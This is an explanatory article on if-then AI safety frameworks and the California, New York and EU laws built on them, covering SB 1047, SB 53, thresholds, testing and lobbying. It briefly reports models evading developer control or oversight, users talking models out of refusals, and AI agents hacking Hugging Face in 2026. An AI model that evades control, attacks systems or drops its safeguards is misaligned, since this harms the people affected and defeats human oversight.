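# How California, New York and the EU wrote AI developers' if-then safety frameworks into law

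## If-then safety frameworks and the ways a law can make them binding

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and by March 2025 twelve companies had frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. All of these began as voluntary promises. Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have attached different legal duties to them, and California legislators have now proposed limits that the state itself would set.

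Most frameworks centre on a promise that if a model reaches a certain ability, the developer will have certain protections in place or stop work until they are. Such a limit places little burden on a developer until a model can do something dangerous, so it should be easier for a legislature to pass than a flat prohibition. It is less clear whether legislatures will accept it as binding law, because a statute can refer to safety frameworks throughout and still leave a developer free to release any model.

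### How an if-then commitment works

The usual introduction to if-then commitments is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) by Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023. His main example is a model that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still would want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove the expertise barrier for anyone with access to it. Karnofsky's commitment against that danger has four parts: a threshold, a test, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing.

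The threshold is a description of the ability. Karnofsky's is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic. A tripwire is a capability threshold that obliges the developer to hold back until some condition is met, and not every threshold in a framework is a tripwire. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, described thresholds as points at which a risk warrants "deeper inspection", and only in some cases stronger safeguards.

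The ability is harder to test for than to describe, because nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would have novices build and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Researchers can instead have volunteers attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a pathogen that does not spread between people. They can also have a human expert stand in for a future model over chat, see where the advice makes a difference, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The most common tests in 2024 were simpler and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology. These are informative mainly when the model does badly, since a model that fails an easy exam is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but passing doesn't show that it would be one. Poor prompting can also hide a model's ability, and memorised answers can make it look more capable than it is.

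Developers therefore build in a margin. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in effective compute, so that training could safely continue during testing.

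Karnofsky's safeguards cover two routes to the dangerous advice. The developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting it through the product. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to be able to steal them, because anyone with a copy can undo the training that makes the model refuse. Both safeguards were difficult in 2024. Users could still talk models out of their refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, and Karnofsky saw no guarantee that anyone would solve the problem by a given date.

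The last part covers that possibility. A developer that lacks the safeguards does not deploy or even store the model, and probably has to pause development earlier, when warning signs appear. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered several cases. If a test gave a warning before the required security was ready, training would pause while staff worked out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would wait for the security measures. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff including the chief executive would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

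Other early frameworks differed most on this last part. OpenAI's framework barred deployment of a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, and barred further development of one that rated "critical". The first version of Google DeepMind's framework also provided for a pause, but it let the company choose the safeguards for each dangerous ability case by case.

### Origins, and the case against waiting for a halt

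METR, then called ARC Evals, had advised Anthropic on its policy. A week after the policy took effect, METR published its own account of such policies, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It covers the four parts above and adds accountability, which means giving outsiders some way to verify that the developer is doing what it promised. METR expected companies' voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

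Governments took up the idea the following spring. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below them. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and nobody could enforce the commitments. In the same announcement, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and said that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. The next day,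 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

Some people who feared advanced AI wanted the simpler policy of stopping development now. Karnofsky had answered them in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) without calling them wrong. He estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI with the wrong goals would end up running the world if developers built advanced AI soon and on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, that covered chips and algorithms as well as large training runs.

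But some people thought the risks far-fetched, and others expected safety research to keep up or cared more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky thought all of these groups could support a conditional pause, because a person who expects no model ever to reach the threshold expects it to require little more than testing. The groups could first agree that some conditions would justify a pause and argue later about which ones. He also worried that a campaign for an immediate halt might produce, for example, a ban only on large training runs. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during such a ban, and progress could leap ahead when it ended.

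This is a prediction about politics, and in 2023 there was little evidence to test it against. Commenters on the post replied that surveys already showed considerable public support for a global pause. METR edited its page that same month, after readers worried that it was presenting conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate one. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also raised a risk that bears directly on the later laws, that governments might "simply enshrine RSPs into regulation, rather than taking more ambitious measures". He judged this risk fairly low because he expected legislators to treat the companies' policies as a minimum where the public wanted stricter rules.

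### Coverage thresholds and capability thresholds

Discussions of these laws often confuse two kinds of threshold. A coverage threshold determines who must obey a law. The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates. A capability threshold describes something dangerous that a model can do, such as coaching a novice through making a weapon.

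Crossing a coverage threshold does not show that a model is dangerous. A company could train a model with twice the threshold of 10^26 operations, find it useless to someone planning a poisoning, and still have to give the state every document the law requires. More worryingly, a small model trained mostly on biology might give real help with a weapon while its developer fell outside the law altogether. Legislators accept this mismatch because a company can count operations and revenue in advance, whereas finding out what a model can do takes the kind of testing described above, and the results are open to dispute.

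Computing power adds to the confusion because it also appears in frameworks. Anthropic's 2023 policy used a fourfold increase in computing power to determine when staff should test again, not as a coverage threshold or a capability threshold.

### Five degrees of legal force

Karnofsky expected industry standards and outside auditors to develop before regulation, which he thought might become feasible in two years or so. About a year after he wrote, California enacted a law built on safety frameworks. How much such a law can do depends on what it requires, and there are roughly five kinds of requirement. To compare them, suppose a developer's tests show its new model crossing the weapons threshold, the safeguards are not ready, and the company wants to release the model anyway.

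1. **A duty to publish a framework.** The developer must show the public its policy, and the content is up to the developer. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded California's SB 53 in July 2025, he presented it as a transparency requirement, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). If the framework of the company in the example contains no promise to hold back, publishing it is all that this duty secures.

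2. **A duty to follow what was published.** SB 53 in its final form includes this as well. Breaking a published promise now breaks the law, so a company whose framework forbids the release cannot lawfully go ahead while that text stands.

3. **A duty to judge the risk acceptable before proceeding.** The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI takes this approach. The developer makes the judgement, but it has to make one whether or not it ever promised to, and a regulator can dispute the result.

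4. **A ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk.** California's SB 1047 contained such a ban, as did the text of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. The company's own opinion of the risk does not settle the matter, since a court can find the risk unreasonable.

5. **A trigger and halt set by the state.** A public body decides what stops the work and for how long. This exists only as a proposal. Under a bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, California's emergency services office could limit computing power and delay a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* (2026).

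Only the last three can stop a developer from releasing a model it wants to release. Under a duty to publish or a duty to follow, the only legal ground for stopping a release is the developer's own framework, and the developer can write weak commitments or weaken strong ones before the release. Revisions are routine. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in 2023 to 3.4. In a field this young, there are often good reasons to revise a framework, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a change improves or weakens it. Bad publicity may well deter a company from deleting an awkward promise, but that pressure existed before the laws did.

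Often a developer could avoid being constrained by its framework without rewriting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve developers, found many commitments too vague to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. Frameworks can also contain exceptions, which a developer could still use if the law required it to follow its framework. METR suggested in 2023 that developers reserve the right to continue their work if competitors were pressing ahead dangerously and other remedies had failed, provided they openly admitted that the work was no longer safe. Anthropic reserved the right to a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in extreme emergencies.

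Under the three stronger duties, the ground for stopping lies outside the developer's own framework, but the duties differ widely. The European duty is the easiest to satisfy on paper because the company judges its own model. To impose a halt over the company's objections, the regulator needs the will and expertise to disagree. It does have a standard to apply, since signatories to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". A ban on unreasonable risk gives the state a stronger case, but the state may have to prove it in court with contested test results, possibly after the release. Letting an agency order a halt in advance avoids that delay but gives officials a technical decision that developers themselves find difficult.

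The main legal events run as follows:

- **29 September 2024:** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047.
- **10 July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the Code of Practice.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act after agreeing changes with the legislature. Illinois follows in 2026 with a law that adds a yearly independent audit.
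- **2 August 2026:** The Commission gains power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- **7 December 2026:** Becker introduces his bill. On the same day California lawmakers introduce a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, as reported in KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).
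- **4 January 2027:** California's new legislative session begins in earnest.

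## SB 1047: the California bill that would have barred deploying models with unreasonable risk

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, few companies had safety frameworks and the Seoul summit was three months away. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to have a framework. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, even if their framework allowed the release. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that other state AI bills of the time dealt with the effects of AI outputs, such as misinformation and discrimination, while SB 1047 mainly covered how developers build and test their models. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

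### Which models the bill covered, and against what harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, as estimated by the developer from average cloud prices. A company that adapted somebody else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the adaptation used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds by 2027 and every year after. The statute set the dollar thresholds, which would have changed only with inflation.

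These thresholds determined which models the bill covered, and a harmless model could cross them. The bill called the dangers it addressed "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook.

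### Duties before training and before use

Under the bill, several duties applied before training began. The developer had to have security strong enough to resist sophisticated attackers and be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and any derivatives under its control. The shutdown duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded.

The bill also required the developer to write a "safety and security protocol", its name for a safety framework. The protocol had to set out tests for unreasonable risk, explain how those tests accounted for later modifications to the model, and describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown. The developer could choose those conditions, but it had to state the protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had met them. Many of the voluntary frameworks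 would have had difficulty meeting that standard.

The company would then have had to follow the protocol as written, put senior staff in charge of it and review it every year. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. It could have rewritten the protocol, provided it published any material change within 30 days.

Once the model existed, the bill required the developer to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It had to do all this before releasing the model publicly or using it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would therefore have had to finish the assessment before using an unreleased model to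 write its software.

### The ban

The bill's strictest clause would have barred a developer from using a covered model outside those exempt purposes, or making it available to the public, "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model "will cause or materially enable a critical harm".

The company in our earlier example wants to release its new model before the safeguards are ready. Under SB 1047, the release would have been illegal if a court found the risk unreasonable, even if the company's framework permitted it. This prohibition is the fourth of the five degrees of legal force. The bill also contained the two weaker state duties, to publish a framework and to follow it.

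The ban worked as an if-then limit because a developer could release a very capable model only if it had good safeguards. In other respects, the ban was looser than the commitments Karnofsky had described. The bill never defined "unreasonable", so no specific test score triggered the ban. A developer could also keep training and storing a model that was too dangerous to use, although its protocol had to aim to avoid producing one. To halt a release, the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge, because no official could do so just by declaring that a model had crossed a line.

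As worded, the ban applied regardless of the developer's effort to reduce the risk, so even a careful developer could break it. Most of the other safety duties required only reasonable care. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. A weak protocol, written to keep the developer's options open, could therefore have been used as evidence against the developer.

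### Audits, incident reports and penalties

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have signed a yearly statement about the harms the model might cause and the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them.

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, even if no one was hurt. The theft of a model's weights would have counted, as would a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53, the law Newsom did sign, has a narrower reporting rule. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, the state said the event did not meet that rule's threshold, and Wiener said Newsom should have gone with the original bill, according to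 *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The bill capped the fine for a first violation at 10 percent of the market cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. For the cheapest covered model, those caps were about $10 million and $30 million. For a billion-dollar training run, they were about $100 million and $300 million. The state could collect these fines only if the violation had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. However, the attorney general could seek an injunction for any violation, and that court order could stop a release before any harm occurred.

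### How the amendments softened the bill

Legislators amended the bill ten times between March and August, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024). The April version required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" about a model before training it, when the model did not yet exist. Industry groups objected to this requirement in a joint letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published by the trade association SIIA (2024). In the final text, developers assessed the model's abilities after training.

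The biggest changes followed a letter of 23 July in which Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood. The company had spent months drafting its own framework and still found many ambiguities when it first launched a product under it. It saw a substantial risk that state agencies would be wrong about which precautions worked. It wanted the state to make developers publish protocols but leave the content to them. Before a catastrophe, the state would act only if a company failed to publish or implement a protocol or made false statements about one, or if a catastrophic risk was imminent. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability.

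Anthropic was in effect asking for a law that required developers to publish a framework and follow it, with the threat of lawsuits afterwards to discourage weak frameworks. It got part of what it wanted when the bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee in August.

| Subject | July text | Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Tests that give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Developers decide what their protocols contain | Reasonable care |
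| Fines on developers before any harm | Large fines for falling short of the required standards | Only for missing protocols, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Mainly for an imminent threat to public safety |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | No new agency | A Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency |
| Deletion of a model's weights | Available as a remedy | Secure storage of a few copies instead | Not named as a remedy |
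| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Required | Removed | Required |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It expected to be able to comply without undue burden. Its remaining worries included the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred. Anthropic called this power, which would have made the ban effective, "a vector for overreach".

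The Senate had passed an earlier, stricter version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate gave its final approval by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### The lobbying

OpenAI wanted Congress to handle the matter. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons risks belong with federal agencies, which have the expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly fair, since OpenAI mentioned the protocols and the Board of Frontier Models only to say that a state was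 the wrong body to oversee them. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act but had no confidence that it would.

Google warned that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told Wiener that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The bill required safety tests for which no accepted benchmarks existed, and the final version did not supply any. It relied on a standard of reasonable care, which courts can apply by comparing a company with its peers, but which gives developers less certainty than a published test would.

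Meta also objected, fearing that developers would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, if the law held them responsible for everything other people did with the code. Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing", and no clause did. But the concern had some basis, because a developer's tests had to allow for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, which anyone with a model's weights can carry out. The developer of a dangerous model would therefore have found it much harder to justify an open release than a release through its own website. Supporters of the bill would call that the right result. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought the bill "well-meaning" but expected its restrictions on open-source development to harm innovation across the country, according to CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State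 Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024).

Other researchers sided with Wiener. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, endorsed the bill in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance team earlier that year, supported it because of his experience there. He said that Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the approval that internal safety rules required. He told The Markup that a company under commercial pressure should not be trusted to follow its own procedures. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented the episode or led an employee to report it promptly.

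Eight of California's Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom on 15 August with serious concerns about the bill. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote to the speaker of the Assembly four days later, after the amendments. They called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and saw too little evidence for such a restrictive law. To stop people from making weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make them, because people in California could still download a model released in another state. However, they praised the new public reporting requirements and said they would support the whistleblower protections.

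A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on broader grounds, criticizing the bill for "demanding unrealistic guarantees". That criticism fit the spring version of the bill better than the version sent to Newsom.

### Newsom's reasons, and how they fit the text

Newsom (2024) rejected some of the industry's arguments in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He did not mention open-source models. He objected that the bill selected models by size, ignored how people use them, might create a false sense of security, and lacked supporting evidence.

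Newsom wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. The coverage rule did leave such models out, and yearly updates would not have fixed this, because the Government Operations Agency could lower the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum cost. Cheap specialised models would have stayed outside the bill, and increasingly capable general models would have fallen outside it as computing became cheaper. Mozilla and two other groups that work on open-source AI had made a related complaint, that the computing thresholds would become obsolete, according to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*.

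Size, though, only determined whether the bill applied. Whether a developer could then release a model depended on what the model could do and how well the safeguards worked. Newsom presented counting computations and evaluating "the system's actual risks" as alternatives, but the bill did both in turn. Its supporters also wanted the cost threshold in order to spare startups. A rule that covered every potentially dangerous model would have required far more companies to do testing, and Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation in the paragraph quoted above.

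The complaint about use was that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents had been making much the same argument since the summer. A company whose covered model only summarised emails would have needed a protocol and a yearly audit, but the setting is a poor guide to the harms the bill addressed. A general-purpose chatbot that summarises emails for one customer may be able to help another make a pathogen, and its developer cannot know in advance who will ask. Sorting systems by use makes more sense for hiring software or medical diagnosis, where the harm arises from a specific task.

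In its July letter, Anthropic had argued that developers should have to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable steps to prevent them, because a developer can train a model to refuse. A laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, so in Anthropic's view courts are right not to blame it.

Newsom worried that the bill would create a "false sense of security" because it didn't cover small models. People might think the state had AI under control while a small, unregulated model did the damage. He offered no evidence that the public would make this mistake, and his veto left both small and large models as unregulated as before. Wiener had pointed out that the alternative was voluntary promises, and that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face. People can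 trust such promises too much as well. Newsom also called for rules that could adapt to a young technology. The bill was more adaptable than he acknowledged, since developers had to review their protocols and the state had to update its guidance every year, but the fixed cost threshold was a real weakness.

His last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He pointed to guidance being developed by the US AI Safety Institute and to risk analyses under way in his own administration. The bill did require developers to consider the institute's guidance, and it required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it. But the objection is hard to dismiss, because the ban would have depended on tests that were still crude in 2024, and judges would have had little else to go on when deciding what was unreasonable.

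Anthropic agreed that the science was immature, but thought that making companies answer for the quality of their protocols would push them to do the missing research. In its August letter, it estimated that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years. Newsom's standard risks delay because much of the evidence he wanted could come only from developers, who, without a law, could choose which tests to run and what to publish.

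### Whether the veto rejected conditional limits

Taken at his word, Newsom vetoed the bill because of how it selected models and because he thought the evidence behind it was thin. None of these four objections was to conditional limits themselves. He did not discuss the ban or the phrase "unreasonable risk" in his veto message, and he wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences.

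Newsom's later actions make his objection to how SB 1047 selected models less convincing. He convened a group of experts on frontier models, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and can also miss a dangerous model from a small developer. SB 53 leaves out the ban on deploying models with unreasonable risk. In a legislative analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom evidently could accept a rough way of selecting models when the law mostly required disclosure. His complaint about "stringent standards" suggests that he would not accept it for a law that could keep a product off the market. It is unknown whether he would have signed the same ban with a better way of selecting models, because the legislature never sent him such a bill.

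## SB 53: California's duty to publish a safety framework and follow it

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars to help California write rules grounded in evidence. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had criticised the bill, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published its conclusions on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener used those conclusions to expand SB 53 from a modest bill about public computing and whistleblowers into one about safety frameworks.

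### The expert report and "trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) addressed what an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio had called the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may impose rules that do no good, while one that waits may have no protection in place when a model becomes dangerous. The California report recommended starting with rules that produce evidence. Developers would publish their safety practices and test results, outside researchers would check them, employees could report problems without fear of punishment, and companies would tell the state about harmful incidents. The report took no position on any particular bill.

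The group called this approach "trust but verify". It argued that the state should draw on developers' expertise, because they know the most about their own models, but that it also needs an independent check on their claims. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to the tobacco and oil companies, which had misrepresented what they knew about smoking and climate change while governments were deciding what to do. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives. They noted that many developers had published thresholds meant to trigger safety measures, and wrote that it was too early to know whether the companies would adhere to them.

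The report also answered Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked evidence about where AI was heading. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people with basic technical training make weapons. In May it added those safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could assist cyberattacks well enough to pass the company's early warning level. The public knew this only because the companies chose to publish it, which was a reason to make publication compulsory.

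### From the July bill to the September law

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 before the bill contained any duty to have a framework, so that vote is little evidence of support for one. Wiener announced the new disclosure duties on 9 July. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that a week later the Assembly's privacy committee added further requirements, which Wiener accepted, and that the committee approved the bill by 9 votes to 0. The committee later gave the vote as 10 to 0. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers would define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them".

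The July text came close to requiring an if-then commitment. Bennett's (2025) *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* set out the committee's amendments, which would have required a developer to publish its thresholds, explain how it would tell whether a model had reached them, and state "the actions the large developer will take if each threshold is attained". The developer could still have chosen weak actions, but readers would have seen them. The first time a model crossed a threshold, the developer would have had 15 days to tell the attorney general.

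Amendments of 5 September removed those requirements and changed the bill so much that the Assembly sent it back to the committee for another hearing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the changes and explained that they were meant to address opponents' concerns. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

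| Subject | July committee text | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | State them, the method of assessment and the action to follow at each | Describe the developer's approach to defining and assessing them |
| First crossing of a threshold | Report it to the attorney general | No separate report |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risk from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
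| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Revenue that triggers the full duties | More than $100 million | More than $500 million, including affiliates |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |

A few of the September changes made the bill stricter. The final text gives some light duties to companies below the revenue line, which had none under the July text. The July text required a developer to "implement" its protocol, and the final text adds that it must "comply with" it. The maximum fine for lesser offences also rose. Under the July text, an accidental, harmless violation could have cost at most $10,000, and only a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger could have cost $10 million.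 The final text sets a single maximum of $1 million for any violation.

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. The company preferred disclosure to what it considered the prescriptive technical mandates of SB 1047, and said that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It also argued that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. SB 53 was close to the law Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, but without the shared liability for catastrophes. SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

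The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further. These three groups first objected, as Newsom had about SB 1047, that a small company can build a dangerous model too. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations, thought a $1 million penalty too high for what might be a paperwork error, and feared that hackers or foreign governments would get hold of the confidential summaries.

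Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. In his signing statement, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Who must comply, and which dangers count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. All these developers must publish a basic report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents, and they must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework.

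The working group had advised against sorting developers by company-wide measures such as revenue. It gave the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model, and the trade associations quoted this passage to the legislature. The act partly addresses this objection by placing lighter duties on smaller developers, but its fines apply only to large frontier developers, so the act sets no fine for a smaller company that fails to report an incident.

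A catastrophic risk, in the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
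- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

These details exclude some serious harms. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital network and directed it at each step, the attack would probably not count under the enacted definition, even if it did a billion dollars of damage, because a person was supervising the model. The July text covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. It also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text counts only a single incident, so a thousand separate million-dollar frauds might not qualify.

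### What a framework must contain

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten things:

1. incorporating national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
2. defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
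4. reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
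9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
10. assessing and managing risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The items on thresholds, safeguards and review resemble the parts of an if-then commitment, but the act does not connect them. It does not set any threshold levels, specify a test, or require a particular response when a model crosses a threshold. The July draft required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail", but the final text omits those words. In its September analysis, the committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

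Two hypothetical companies could both describe their approach to thresholds, as SB 53 requires, and still take on very different obligations. The first sets its biological threshold at giving a novice a 10 percent chance of making a weapon, and promises not to release a model that crosses it until outside testers have tried and failed to break the safeguards. The second sets its threshold at replacing a team of weapons scientists, and promises only that its executives will then consider further measures. If each company trains a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, the first must hold its model back until the testing is done, while the second may release its model the same day.

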